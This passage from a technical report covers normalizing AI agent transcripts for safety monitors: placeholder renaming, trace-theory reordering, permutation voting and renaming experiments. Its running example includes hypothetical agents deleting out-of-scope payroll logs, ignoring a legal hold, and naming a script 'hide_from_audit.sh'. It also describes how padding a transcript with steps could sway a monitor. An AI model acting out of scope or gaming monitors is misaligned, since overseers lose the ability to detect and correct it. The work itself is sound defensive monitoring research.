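Finally, each distinct name gets a placeholder, which replaces all its mentions. The table below compares Ana's run with Raj's, which uses a different tool library. For simplicity, we assume that /var/log/billing/ contains only last month's logs.

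| Step | Ana's log | Raj's log | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | read_file: ~/billing/retention.txt | fs.read: /home/raj/billing/retention.txt | read_file: FILE_1 |
| s2 | shell: ls /var/log/billing/ | fs.list: /var/log/billing | list_directory: DIR_1 |
| s3 | make_archive: /var/log/billing/ to /mnt/backup/billing.tar | fs.archive: /var/log/billing to /mnt/backup/billing.tar | create_archive: DIR_1 to FILE_2 |
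| s4 | check_archive: /mnt/backup/billing.tar | fs.verify: /mnt/backup/billing.tar | verify_archive: FILE_2 |
| s5 | shell: cd /var/log && rm -r billing | fs.delete: /var/log/billing, recursive | delete: DIR_1, recursive |

The two logs are now identical. The placeholders still show that the agent archived a directory, checked the archive, and then deleted the same directory.

Human reviewers need the original names, so the normalizer keeps a table that reverses the replacement:

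| Placeholder | Name in Ana's run | Name in Raj's run | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| USER_1 | ana | raj | Made the request; ordinary account |
| FILE_1 | /home/ana/billing/retention.txt | /home/raj/billing/retention.txt | Belongs to USER_1; home directory; in scope |
| DIR_1 | /var/log/billing/ | /var/log/billing/ | Belongs to the system; system logs; in scope |
| FILE_2 | /mnt/backup/billing.tar | /mnt/backup/billing.tar | Created in this run; backup disk; in scope |

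The monitor receives the placeholders and their descriptions. Only the original names are reserved for reviewers. If the monitor reports a suspicious deletion of DIR_2, a reviewer can look up which directory that was.

Maziarz and colleagues designed their summaries of program expressions to be reversible in a similar sense. An expression rebuilt from a summary is alpha-equivalent to the original, so the summary loses only the bound names. An engineer can test a transcript normalizer the same way, by restoring the names and checking that the result belongs to the original's equivalence class. The restored text won't show whether the agent wrote a tilde or the full path, so the operator should also keep the raw transcript. Both the table and the raw transcript need access controls, because they contain the personal data that the placeholders replace.

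### Why a path needs more than one label

The simplest way to mask paths is to replace each one with the word PATH, but this removes details that a monitor often needs. Software that analyses system logs does something similar to group messages of the same kind. In an example from *Optimized Log Parsing with Syntactic Modifications* (Enan and Uddin, 2025), a log parser replaces both numbers in "Reading broadcast variable 11 took 15 ms" with the same wildcard.

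The next table shows what remains of step s5 under three kinds of label. It covers the original run, the payroll variant, and a third run in which the agent lists, archives, verifies and deletes the payroll logs and never touches the billing logs.

| Labels | Original run | Payroll variant | Payroll logs throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | delete PATH | delete PATH | delete PATH |
| Numbered | delete PATH_2 | delete PATH_4 | delete PATH_2 |
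| Numbered and typed | delete DIR_1 (system logs, in scope) | delete DIR_2 (system logs, out of scope) | delete DIR_1 (system logs, out of scope) |

If every path gets the same label, no monitor can tell the billing deletion from the payroll deletion. Numbered labels are enough to expose the payroll variant, because PATH_4 is a directory the agent never archived. But they can't expose the last run, where the agent works on the wrong directory throughout, because its steps follow the same pattern as the original's and so get the same numbers. Ana's request still mentions billing logs, but nothing in the paths shows that PATH_2 is something else.

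A typed placeholder adds facts such as the item's owner, its location, and a scope label showing whether it falls within the user's request. Here only the scope label distinguishes the two directories, since both belong to the system and contain logs. In other cases the owner is the relevant fact, for example when an agent opens a file in another user's home directory.

Someone has to decide which paths are in scope. An operator can list the permitted paths before the run, but that only works for predictable tasks. A language model could infer the scope from the request, but its answer might change with the directory's name, which would move the inconsistency from the monitor to the normalizer. A wrong scope label is also hard for the monitor to correct once the original name is removed.

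A more cautious option is to keep the informative words and write DIR_1 (billing logs). The monitor can then compare the label with the request. Its output may still change if the company renames the directory to "invoices", but this may matter little if such changes are rare.

### Which names carry evidence

Whether a name is arbitrary depends on the question. *RealVul* (Cao, Liao and Shang, 2024) trained language models to find security flaws in web programs. It renamed variables to var0, var1 and so on, because a variable's name doesn't show whether its data is dangerous. It kept the names of programmer-defined functions, because these describe what the functions do.

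Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, by contrast, kept the names of variables and functions, because their models identify a program's author and naming habits are evidence of who wrote the code. An attacker tries to fool these models by rewriting the program without changing what it does, and the paper normalizes 35 of the 42 kinds of rewriting in a known attack. Keeping the names agrees with Bounite and Iklassov's rule that what counts as content depends on the claim under test.

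For a monitor that checks whether an agent stayed within its task, a reasonable starting point would be:

| Kind of name | Usually arbitrary | Usually evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User account | ana or raj | Root or another privileged account; who owns the file |
| Host | The number in web-17 | Production or test; inside or outside the company |
| File | The title of a report | The file type, such as a private key, program or database |
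| Directory | The name of a project folder | A system directory, a backup or another user's home |
| Tool | read_file or fs.read | What the tool does and whether its effects are reversible |
| Session or process number | The digits | Whether two mentions match |

These facts should come from reliable records where possible. A machine called db-test-3 may serve customers, so the company's inventory is a better source for the label "production" than the machine's name.

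Names that the agent invents are difficult to normalize because they can show what it intends. They are the closest thing in a transcript to bound variables, so by alpha-equivalence they should be arbitrary. But if an agent saves a script as hide_from_audit.sh, replacing that name with FILE_3 may discard the clearest sign of its intent. If such names are kept, a harmless script with an alarming name may raise the score, so the operator has to choose which risk is more acceptable.

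### Leaving variants apart and merging things that differ

Normalizers can make two kinds of error. They can give equivalent transcripts different canonical forms, for instance because the lookup table lacks an alias, or they can give transcripts with different meanings the same form, as the single PATH label does. Maziarz and colleagues call the corresponding errors in program comparison false negatives and false positives.

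A flip-rate test can reveal only equivalent variants that normalization failed to merge. Engineers can find these, as well as text with different meanings that was wrongly merged, without running the monitor. They check that the canonical text stays the same after edits that preserve the meaning and changes after edits that alter it.

Wang and colleagues calculated how much accuracy a merger can cost. A monitor must give one verdict to all transcripts with the same canonical form, so the best it can do is to choose the verdict that is right most often. The highest possible accuracy is therefore

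*Σ over canonical forms C of max over verdicts v of P(C, v)*,

where *P(C, v)* is the probability that a transcript has the form *C* and the correct verdict *v*. Merging two forms can never raise this maximum, and lowers it if the forms have different most likely verdicts. Suppose 1,000 runs all end in "delete PATH", of which 990 deleted billing logs and 10 deleted payroll logs. The best monitor calls every run safe. It is 99 percent accurate, but it misses every violation.

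Normalization is especially risky when a change works in only one direction. In an example by Wang and colleagues, an attacker can turn a rare input into either of two common inputs with different labels, but can't change either common input. A classifier that treats the common inputs separately can be right 98 percent of the time under attack. If the normalizer puts all three inputs in one class, the highest possible accuracy falls to 49 percent.

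A similar merger happens if the billing and payroll paths can both be shortened to log/, so the normalizer should treat log/ as a separate, unresolved name unless the working directory shows which path it refers to.

Even if each rule is correct, running them in the wrong order can leave two forms of the same name different. Suppose one rule replaces the exact text /var/log/billing/ with DIR_1 and a later rule removes trailing slashes. The same path written without the slash won't get the label. Rules may also undo each other forever, for example if one changes fs.read to read_file and another changes it back.

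Wang and colleagues' practical algorithm applies its rules repeatedly until none of them changes the text. To make sure the algorithm stops, they give each text a non-negative score and use rules that lower the score. If the score starts at *s* and every change lowers it by more than *ε*, the algorithm finishes within *s/ε* rounds. For transcripts, the score could be the number of non-standard spellings. The algorithm can finish without bringing all equivalent inputs to the same form, and Wang and colleagues describe it as a heuristic that approximates the exact normal form. The proof that canonicalization gives invariance applies only to variants that reach the same text.

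Tests of log parsers show why a normalizer also needs to be checked word by word. Enan and Uddin tested six parsers that look for patterns in the text and four that use trained models. On average, the pattern-based parsers put 78 percent of messages into the correct group, but correctly separated fixed words from variable ones in only 27 percent. The parsers that use trained models grouped 75 percent correctly and separated the words correctly in 72 percent. A transcript normalizer could likewise group most transcripts correctly while masking words that the monitor needs.

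When it is unclear whether two names are equivalent, it is usually safer for the normalizer to keep them distinct, because the monitor can still treat them alike but can't recover a distinction that the normalizer has removed. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest using the normalizer for fully reversible changes and training for the rest.

### How to number the placeholders

Numbering by first appearance is the simplest scheme. The first file in the transcript becomes FILE_1, the next new file FILE_2, and so on. The numbers don't depend on the original names, so Ana's and Raj's runs match.

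The labels do depend on what came earlier. If the agent reads a file of notes before s1, the notes become FILE_1, the retention rule becomes FILE_2 and the archive becomes FILE_3, which changes the text of s1, s3 and s4. DIR_1 keeps its label only because directories have their own counter. If the agent reads the notes after s5 instead, they become FILE_3 and no earlier label changes. When a monitor follows a run live, the labels it has already processed therefore remain valid, and the operator may be able to reuse earlier computation.

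The run with the extra step belongs to a different equivalence class, so invariance doesn't require the same verdict. But a small difference in behaviour has caused many differences in the text, which may affect the monitor's verdict. De Bruijn's distances would limit this effect, since an extra name changes only the distances that span it, but they would be hard to read because the same file would have a different number at each mention.

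Labels based on roles are more stable. If the retention rule is always RULE and the archive is always ARCHIVE, an inserted step changes neither label. But someone must assign the roles, and a carelessly defined role can hide a violation. For example, if SOURCE_LOGS means "the logs that the agent archived", it fits the payroll logs in the run that used them throughout. A run with two archives needs ARCHIVE_1 and ARCHIVE_2, which brings back the numbering problem on a smaller scale.

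A third option is a hash, a short code computed from some content. Its effect depends on what the normalizer hashes:

- A hash of the path doesn't change when steps are added or moved, but /home/ana/ and /home/raj/ produce different codes, so the two runs no longer match.
- A hash of the file's contents ignores the path. But it changes whenever the agent edits the file, and identical copies get the same label even if they belong to different users.
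- A hash of the way the transcript uses a name can ignore both, but a change elsewhere may alter many labels. *Hashing Modulo Context-Sensitive α-Equivalence* (2024) describes this problem for programs, where a new context may change the hash of every part of an expression.

For most monitors, numbering items in order of first appearance, with separate counters and typed labels, seems the best compromise. The labels are easy to read and check, and earlier ones don't change as the run grows. A monitor may read a long transcript in several pieces. If the count restarts in each piece, FILE_1 can refer to different files, so the normalizer should number the whole run before dividing it.

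### Combining renaming with reordering

Numbering by first appearance can conflict with reordering. In the running example, swapping s1 and s2 causes no trouble because one involves a file and the other a directory. But suppose the agent reads the retention rule and the notes in two independent steps. Whichever it reads first becomes FILE_1, so the two orders produce different labels throughout the transcript. The labels still differ after sorting puts the steps back in the same order.

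The normalizer should therefore fix the order of the steps before assigning numbers, using only information that doesn't depend on the names or their numbers, such as the tool and the type of file. If two independent steps still look alike, it can write out both orders, number the names in each, and keep the text that comes first alphabetically. Every version of the transcript leads to the same set of candidates, so the choice is always the same. Ten indistinguishable steps would require millions of candidates, so the normalizer would then need to tell the steps apart by how later steps use each file.

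Permutation voting needs the same precaution. If the normalizer labels files by number in the order received and then shuffles the steps, the labels still reveal the original order, for example when FILE_2 comes before FILE_1. The average might then differ between versions. Assigning the numbers from the canonical order before shuffling prevents this.

Maziarz and colleagues left reordering out of their method even for programs. They treat it as a wider form of equivalence, because the order of definitions can express a choice about when a program does its work. The same concern applies to an agent's transcript, since the monitor may also need to judge the order of steps.

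## Which steps can be reordered, and how scores from several orders are combined

The dependencies between a transcript's steps determine which orders are equivalent, so an operator must identify them before a normalizer can put the steps into a standard order. The operator can then either give the monitor the steps in one standard order or combine the monitor's scores from several equivalent orders.

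### When one step depends on another

A later step depends on an earlier one if at least one of these conditions holds:

- It uses the earlier step's output. In Ana's transcript, s3 archives the files that s2 listed.
- Both steps touch the same resource and at least one of them changes it. For example, s3 writes the archive and s4 reads it.
- The agent knew something relevant only because of the earlier step. For example, it knew that it could delete the logs because it had read the retention rule in s1.

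The shared-resource condition comes from research on processors that share memory. *Generating Representative Executions* (Maarand and Uustalu, 2017) treats two events on different processors as dependent if they access the same location and at least one writes to it. Two reads of the same file are therefore independent. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent run tools at the same time unless one call needs another's output or a change the other makes to a shared resource.

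A monitor also needs the knowledge condition. The call in s4 names only the archive and the call in s5 names only the billing directory, so neither outputs nor shared resources fix their order. Without the knowledge condition, the monitor would treat early deletion as a harmless variant. It would also treat reading the retention rule after the deletion as harmless, because the deletion call contains nothing from the rule's text.

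| Dependencies that the normalizer recognizes | Admissible orders, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Outputs and shared resources | 10 |
| The same, plus knowledge that s5 needs from s1 and s4 | 4 |
| The same, plus knowledge that s3 needs from s1 | 2 |

If the retention rule affects only the deletion, s2 to s5 must stay in sequence and s1 can go in any of the four places before s5, which gives four admissible orders. If the rule also determines what the archive must contain, only two orders are admissible. From here on, we assume the first case.

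Knowledge can also make an action worse. Suppose an agent reads a notice that the logs are under a legal hold and then deletes them anyway. Swapping the two steps would make the transcript show an agent that learned of the hold only after deleting the logs.

The agent's own comments also constrain the order. A comment such as "Having read the rule, I'll delete the logs" makes no sense before s1. The normalizer should move each comment together with its tool call, and treat a mention of an earlier step as a dependency. It should not move any step past a user's message, since the message may change what the agent is allowed to do. Processors have a similar restriction, called a fence, which certain memory operations cannot be moved past.

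### Mazurkiewicz traces

Concurrency theory, which studies systems where several things can happen at once, has a formal model for this kind of reordering. Mazurkiewicz's *Introduction to Trace Theory* dates the model to 1977 and gives databases as one motivation. A database can process two independent transactions in either order, but it must not reorder conflicting ones.

The model starts with a set of actions and a symmetric dependency relation *D*, in which every action depends on itself. Any two actions that *D* doesn't relate are independent. Two sequences are equivalent if repeatedly swapping neighbouring independent actions can turn one into the other. A Mazurkiewicz trace is an equivalence class of sequences, unlike an engineer's "trace", which is the log of a single run.

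Suppose *a* depends on both *b* and *c*, but *b* and *c* are independent. Mazurkiewicz shows that the sequence *abbca* then belongs to a trace whose three members are *abbca*, *abcba* and *acbba*. The *c* can move past either *b*, but not past an *a*.

One can also draw a trace as a graph, with an arrow from each step to every later step that depends on it. Kuske notes that the orders compatible with such a graph form exactly one trace. Two transcripts are therefore equivalent exactly when they contain the same steps and every dependent pair appears in the same order, which an engineer can check without searching through swaps. In Mazurkiewicz's example, keeping only the *a*'s and *b*'s gives *abba* for all three sequences, and keeping only the *a*'s and *c*'s gives *aca*.

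Some monitors can work directly on the graph. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) interprets formal rules about a running system over traces, so each rule applies to the whole class of orders rather than to one recorded order. A language model, however, takes text as input, which must list the steps in some order.

Mazurkiewicz's dependency relation is fixed in advance, but Maarand and Uustalu use a generalization in which it can change with what has already happened. Agents need this flexibility because deleting the files under /home/ana/billing/old/ and reading the payroll logs are normally independent, but not if an earlier step made "old" a link to the payroll directory. In the generalized theory, equivalent beginnings must produce the same dependencies, since otherwise the equivalence classes would not be well defined.

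### Finding the dependencies

Tool descriptions often don't show which tool has to come first. *SkillGraph* (2026) gives the example of a currency converter that works properly only after another tool has listed the supported currencies. The descriptions don't mention this, but successful agents consistently call the tools in that order. Such a pattern suggests that the order matters, although a common order can also be a habit.

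Yue and colleagues asked language models to label the dependencies among 50,011 tools. Three models voted on each pair and a fourth broke ties. They found 43,087 "hard" dependencies, where one tool requires the other, and 104,416 "soft" ones, where the order is not mandatory. A monitor may need to preserve soft orderings that a scheduler can ignore. For example, deletion can run without verification, so a scheduler might class that ordering as soft, but Ana's case depends on it.

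In *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) infer dependencies between steps by comparing many successful runs of the same task. In one of their cloud-computing examples, an agent must create a network first, but can then create a virtual switch and a security group in either order. If both orders appear in the logs, they can conclude that neither step requires the other.

The method therefore needs varied logs. The researchers measured variety as the share of truly independent pairs that appeared in both orders. The inferred dependencies had an F1 score of 0.41 at 80 percent variety and 0.87 at 90 percent. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of inferred dependencies that are correct with the share of true dependencies found.

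Li and colleagues also point out that the two possible errors are not equally harmful. A false dependency makes an agent wait unnecessarily, while a missing one can make it act too early and crash. They therefore recommend accepting a dependency if its estimated probability is at least one third. On a genetics workflow with 48 true dependencies, their method missed four and added 20 false ones. A monitor's operator should also prefer false dependencies to missing ones, because a false dependency leaves some harmless variants in separate classes, while a missing one can put a variant with early deletion in the same class as the original.

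Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, had a language model draw the graph for each transcript. The model added an arrow from one step to a later one only if the later step used something concrete from the earlier one, such as a number or a web address, to reach the final answer. To shorten training examples, they then removed steps that did not contribute to the final answer. If an agent read a legal-hold notice and ignored it, this method would probably remove the step where it read the notice, so a monitor needs a broader definition of dependency.

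When two other models replaced GPT-5.4 as the annotator, their choices of which steps to keep matched GPT-5.4's with F1 scores of 0.865 and 0.727. These scores measure agreement on steps, not on individual arrows, but they suggest that a graph can vary with the annotator. If an annotator also gave different graphs for the original and swapped versions of a transcript, the two versions might not reach the same canonical form.

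For this reason, fixed rules are a better starting point. For each call, the normalizer can record which resources the tool reads and which it changes. If it doesn't recognize a tool, it can treat the call as depending on every earlier step, and every later step as depending on the call. The operator can add the knowledge dependencies that the policy implies, such as verification before deletion. A language model could suggest further dependencies for a person to approve, but it shouldn't decide them separately for each transcript.

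### Putting the steps into one standard order

The Foata normal form is a standard way to choose one representative of a trace. It arranges the steps in layers:

1. Put every step that depends on no earlier step into the first layer.
2. Remove those steps from the graph and put every step that is now free into the next layer.
3. Repeat until no steps remain, then sort each layer by a fixed rule.

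In a Foata normal form, steps in the same layer are independent, and every step after the first layer depends on at least one step in the layer before it. *The theory of reachability in trace-pushdown systems* (2025) notes that each trace has exactly one such form. Yue and colleagues use the same kind of layering to decide which tool calls can run together.

Maarand and Uustalu apply the normal form to a small program in which two processors each set their own flag and then read the other's. If each processor keeps to its program order, the four operations can interleave in six ways. Four of these always end in the same state, and the normal form keeps only one of those four, so an analyst has three cases to check instead of six.

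In Ana's transcript, the layers are {s1, s2}, {s3}, {s4} and {s5}. All four admissible orders give the same layers, so a fixed rule for sorting s1 and s2 completes the canonical order. The rule must not depend on names or placeholder numbers, for the same reasons as when renaming and reordering are combined.

The Foata form can separate a step from the action it explains. Here s1, where the agent reads the rule, moves to the front even if it came just before the agent deleted the logs. The normalizer can instead put every step as late as possible by reversing the transcript, building the layers, and reversing the result. Mazurkiewicz's theory supports this too, because reversing two equivalent sequences gives two equivalent sequences. Ana's layers then become {s2}, {s3}, {s1, s4} and {s5}, which puts the rule next to the deletion it permits. The operator can use whichever form the monitor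 scores more accurately.

Reordering also causes problems when a monitor follows a run live. If the agent reads an unrelated file after s5, the Foata form moves that read into the first layer, which changes text the monitor has already processed. *The theory of reachability in trace-pushdown systems* gives the general version of this problem. If one splits a trace in two, the normal forms of the halves need not appear as pieces of the whole trace's normal form. The operator can limit these changes by ordering each stretch between user messages separately.

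### Drawing several orders

The number of admissible orders grows quickly. Two independent chains of ten steps can interleave in 184,756 ways, even with the order within each chain fixed. Counting the orders of an arbitrary graph is #P-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2ⁿ* (2026) gives an exact algorithm whose running time grows roughly as 1.791ⁿ for *n* steps. For 50 steps, 1.791ⁿ is more than four trillion, and this leaves out the smaller factors in the running time.

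Voting can use a random sample of the admissible orders without counting them all. The survey *Linear extensions of finite posets* (2023) describes several ways to draw one. The algorithm in *Generating uniform linear extensions using few random bits* (2025) gives every order the same probability and uses about 1.83*n*³ ln *n* random bits on average. For 50 steps, that is about 900,000 bits, which is little work compared with running a language model.

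A simpler method is to pick one of the available steps at random, update the list, and repeat. This always produces an admissible order, but not all orders are equally likely. In Ana's transcript, s1 and s2 are available at the start, so s1 comes first half the time. The four orders, with s1 first, second, third and last, have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

Orders can have unequal probabilities without breaking invariance if the probabilities depend only on the graph, and an operator could use this to favour the orders that agents usually produce. Li and colleagues model agents as favouring steps that many later steps depend on. In the simplest version of their formula, s2 would come first two-thirds of the time, because three steps depend on it directly or indirectly and only one depends on s1. They present this model as a convenient assumption and don't claim that it describes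 how agents really choose.

### The voting procedure

Permutation voting with *k* votes works as follows:

1. Put the transcript into canonical form, with placeholders numbered from the canonical order.
2. Compute a random seed from the canonical text and a secret key.
3. Use the seed to draw *k* admissible orders. If there are no more than *k*, use them all.
4. Run the monitor once on each order, leaving the placeholders unchanged.
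5. Combine the scores and compare the result with a threshold chosen for that method of combining them.
6. Store the orders and scores so that an auditor can check the verdict.

The secret key makes it harder to predict which orders the monitor will read. Without it, a person who knew the procedure could add harmless steps until the draw looked favourable.

The operator should run each pass on a new order where possible. Let *b* be the variance of a monitor's score between orders and *w* the variance between reruns of one order. The mean of *k* runs on a single order has variance *b + w/k*, while the mean of one run on each of *k* independently drawn orders has variance *(b + w)/k*. A transcript whose steps form a single chain of dependencies has only one admissible order, so voting on it is the same as rerunning the monitor.

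*Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar procedure for language models that rank lists. They shuffle the list, collect a ranking for each shuffle, and choose the ranking that is closest overall to the ones collected. Five runs gave 67 percent of the improvement that twenty gave. A monitor's outputs are simpler to combine because they are single scores or verdicts.

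*Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (Liusie, Fathullah and Gales, 2024) averages a model's probabilities over all *K*! orders of the *K* answers to a multiple-choice question. This removes the effect of order completely, but it takes 24 passes for just four answers. Rotating the list so that each answer appears once in each position approximates this average in only *K* passes. Transcripts generally don't allow rotation. For example, moving the last of Ana's steps to the front would show the agent deleting the logs before archiving them.

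### Mean, median, majority or maximum

The next table shows three hypothetical transcripts, each with scores from five orders. The threshold is 0.70.

| Scores | Mean | Median | Votes for "unsafe" | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.71, 0.72, 0.74, 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 4 of 5 | 0.75 |
| 0.60, 0.65, 0.68, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 2 of 5 | 0.97 |
| 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 1 of 5 | 0.95 |

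The mean depends on the value of every score, and its expected value equals the average over all the orders the operator draws from. But a single extreme score can move it across the threshold, as the 0.20 does in the first row. The median is less sensitive to such outliers. With an odd number of votes, it gives the same verdict as the majority, because it exceeds the threshold exactly when more than half of the scores do. Unlike a majority vote, the median also gives the operator a score, which can be used to rank transcripts or apply a different threshold later.

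If a monitor returns only verdicts, the operator can take a majority vote. With five orders, the operator can stop as soon as three verdicts match. If each order has a 70 percent chance of returning "unsafe", this reduces the average number of passes from 5 to 3.9. Stopping early saves compute but adds some delay, because the orders have to run one after another instead of in parallel.

Taking the maximum score flags a transcript if it would be flagged in any order. This is the most sensitive of the four methods and the most likely to raise false alarms. Suppose an unsafe transcript has a 30 percent chance of being flagged in each order. With five independent votes, the maximum catches it 83 percent of the time and a majority vote catches it 16 percent of the time. But if a harmless transcript has a 1 percent chance of being flagged in each order, the maximum raises the false-positive rate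 to *1 − 0.99⁵*, or about 4.9 percent.

An operator who switches to the maximum therefore needs to raise the threshold to keep the overall false-positive rate at 1 percent. If the five scores are independent, each can have a false-positive rate of only about 0.2 percent. In practice they are rarely independent, because a harmless transcript that looks suspicious in one order often looks suspicious in another. If all five scores were always identical, taking the maximum would leave the rate at 1 percent with no change to the threshold.

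It is safer to compute the combined score for a set of harmless transcripts and choose the threshold from those results. This accounts for the dependence between scores, and it is also necessary for the other methods. For example, if each of five independent votes has a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a majority vote has a rate of about 0.001 percent, but at the same threshold it could also miss many violations that a single pass would catch.

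### What voting does to agreement and accuracy

Let *p* be the probability of an "unsafe" verdict when the monitor reads a randomly drawn order. For an odd number *k* of independent votes, the probability of an "unsafe" majority is

*P = Σ from j = (k + 1)/2 to k of C(k, j) pʲ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ*,

where *C(k, j)* is the number of ways to choose *j* votes out of *k*. Two separate runs, each with freshly drawn orders, disagree with probability *2P(1 − P)*.

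| Chance of "unsafe" per order | One order | Five votes | Fifteen votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 43% | 34% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 27% | 9.5% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 1.7% | Under 0.01% |

Voting helps most when the monitor clearly favors one verdict. If each vote has a 0.5 chance of flagging the transcript, adding votes doesn't reduce disagreement. At 0.55, it would take roughly 270 votes to reduce disagreement to the level that fifteen votes achieve at 0.7.

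These disagreements arise because each run draws its own orders. Seeding the draw from the canonical form makes every run use the same orders, which removes this source of disagreement even with a single vote. The monitor's own randomness may remain, and more votes usually reduce its effect. The only other reason to run more than one pass is to improve accuracy.

Majority voting increases the chance that the monitor's most common verdict wins, whether or not it is correct. If each vote on a transcript is "unsafe" with probability *p* = 0.7, the majority verdict is "unsafe" 70 percent of the time with one vote, 84 percent with five and 95 percent with fifteen. If the transcript is actually safe, the chance of a correct verdict therefore falls from 30 percent to 16 and then 5 percent.

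For a whole set of transcripts, this limits how accurate voting can be. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 unsafe transcripts each have a 0.7 chance of an "unsafe" verdict in any one order, and the other 200 have a 0.3 chance. The monitor catches 620 on average with one vote per transcript, and about 770 with fifteen. With unlimited votes it would catch only 800, because it would miss the other 200 every time.

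### Errors that every order shares

Voting removes errors that vary with the order of the steps, but not errors that occur in every order. A monitor that flags any mention of backups as suspicious will do so wherever the archive appears. Tang and colleagues prove that their combined ranking approaches the true one as the number of shuffles grows, but the proof assumes that the model always gets part of the ranking right and that its remaining errors are random. A bias that is the same in every shuffle would violate that assumption.

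Correlation between errors limits the benefit in a similar way. If each score has an error variance of *σ²* and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the mean of *k* scores has an error variance of

*σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)*.

If the votes have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five of them reduces the variance to 60 percent of a single vote's, and adding more votes can't reduce it below 50 percent.

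Even a position bias may remain after scores from several orders are combined. Liusie and colleagues distinguish a model's general sensitivity to order from a consistent preference for one position, such as answer A. In a multiple-choice question, averaging over all the orders cancels that preference because every answer appears in each position equally often. In a transcript, dependencies between steps rule out some orders, so a step may not appear in every position. The deletion comes last in all four of Ana's admissible orders, so a monitor that gives too much weight to the final step will make the same mistake in every vote.

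## Experiments that rename or mask identifiers in code and logs

Once a normalizer has replaced the names in Ana's and Raj's transcripts with placeholders, a monitor will treat the two alike, but it may judge both less accurately. The best controlled evidence on whether renaming reduces accuracy comes from program code. Consistently renaming identifiers doesn't change what a program does, so researchers can show a model the same program with different identifiers and compare its answers.

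Renaming or masking identifiers can lower accuracy for two reasons. The old name may have held information that the new one lacks, as when DIR_2 replaces /var/log/payroll/. More descriptive placeholders address this problem. The new text may also look unlike the model's training data, in which case the model may process it less accurately even though nothing relevant is missing. The remedy then is to use more ordinary names or train the model on placeholders.

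### How much accuracy falls when names disappear

Accuracy can fall sharply even in a task where names should not matter. In *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 64 models to work out the type signatures of Haskell functions. A type signature states what kind of input a function takes and what kind of output it returns. For example, if *ord* turns a character into a whole number, then applying *ord* to every character in a string must give a list of whole numbers.

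Their benchmark, TF-Bench, has 188 such tasks. Each gives a function's code and the signatures of all the functions it calls, which is enough to deduce the answer. A second version of the benchmark rewrites every name. Types such as Int and Bool become T1 and T2, functions become f1 and f2, and the letters that stand for arbitrary types become t1 and t2. The rewritten tasks still compile, and a compiler-checked proof determines whether a model's answer is equivalent to the correct one.

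| Model | Accuracy with original names (%) | Accuracy with rewritten names (%) | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 81.9 | 52.7 | 64.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.4 | 55.9 | 61.8 |
| o3-mini | 90.4 | 48.4 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 38.1 | 45.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80.9 | 33.5 | 41.5 |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest ratio of rewritten to original accuracy, at only about 64 percent. Its ratio was the highest partly because it did worse than most of the other models with the original names, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more of the rewritten tasks. A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean high accuracy, since a model that solved 10 percent of both versions would have a perfect ratio.

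Letting a model reason at length before it answered narrowed the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 78.2 to 83.5 percent on the original tasks and from 30.3 to 51.1 percent on the rewritten ones. This suggests that a monitor reading placeholders needs to reason at length before it gives a verdict, which uses more compute on each pass. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may show a smaller drop on rewritten tasks.

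Memorization may explain part of the drop. The functions come from Haskell's standard library, which is older than any of the models, so a model that recognizes a function's name may recall its signature instead of inferring it. A company's private transcripts are unlikely to be in a monitor's training data, so changing the identifiers in them would interfere less with recall.

In code search, the loss from renaming depends on what else the text contains. *CLARC* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,245 pairs, each with a C or C++ function and a description of what it does. A search model converts the descriptions and functions into lists of numbers, then ranks the functions by how close their lists are to that of a given description. *CLARC* replaces names with either neutral placeholders, such as func_a and var_b, or random names. The next table gives the percentage of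 searches in which the correct function came first.

| Kind of function | Search model | Original names | Neutral placeholders | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the standard library | Voyage-code-3 | 81.0 | 76.1 | 72.7 |
| | OpenAI-text-embedding-large | 71.7 | 59.9 | 48.9 |
| Uses the project's own types | Voyage-code-3 | 85.9 | 68.2 | 56.8 |
| | OpenAI-text-embedding-large | 71.9 | 25.0 | 19.2 |
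| Calls the project's own helper functions | Voyage-code-3 | 74.4 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| | OpenAI-text-embedding-large | 66.4 | 20.0 | 20.2 |

With neutral placeholders, Voyage's model scored 5 points lower on the simplest functions and 18 points lower on those that used the project's own types. CLARC attributes the difference to the names of those types, from which the models had inferred what the function was for. Renaming removes the same kind of information from a transcript wherever a name is the only sign of what something is, as "payroll" is in Ana's case.

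A definition can partly make up for a missing name. In the last two rows, the text of each function includes the code of its helpers. With that code included, placeholders lowered the score of Voyage's model by 25 points on a 100-point measure of ranking quality. They lowered it by 39 points in another version of the test, where the helpers were separate search items. Two of the three other recent models showed the same pattern, although the two versions also differ in what counts as a correct result. By analogy, a monitor that sees a tool's description should depend less on the tool's name.

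A monitor's task is closer to giving a verdict than to ranking, and Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested verdicts directly. They showed language models a function and a one-sentence description and asked whether the two matched. Each function either kept its original identifiers or had them replaced with names of similar meaning, neutral placeholders such as func0 and var0, or misleading names taken from an unrelated function. The researchers renamed only identifiers that the function itself defined. Half of the descriptions were correct, so guessing would score 50 percent.

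| Model | Original names | Similar names | Neutral placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
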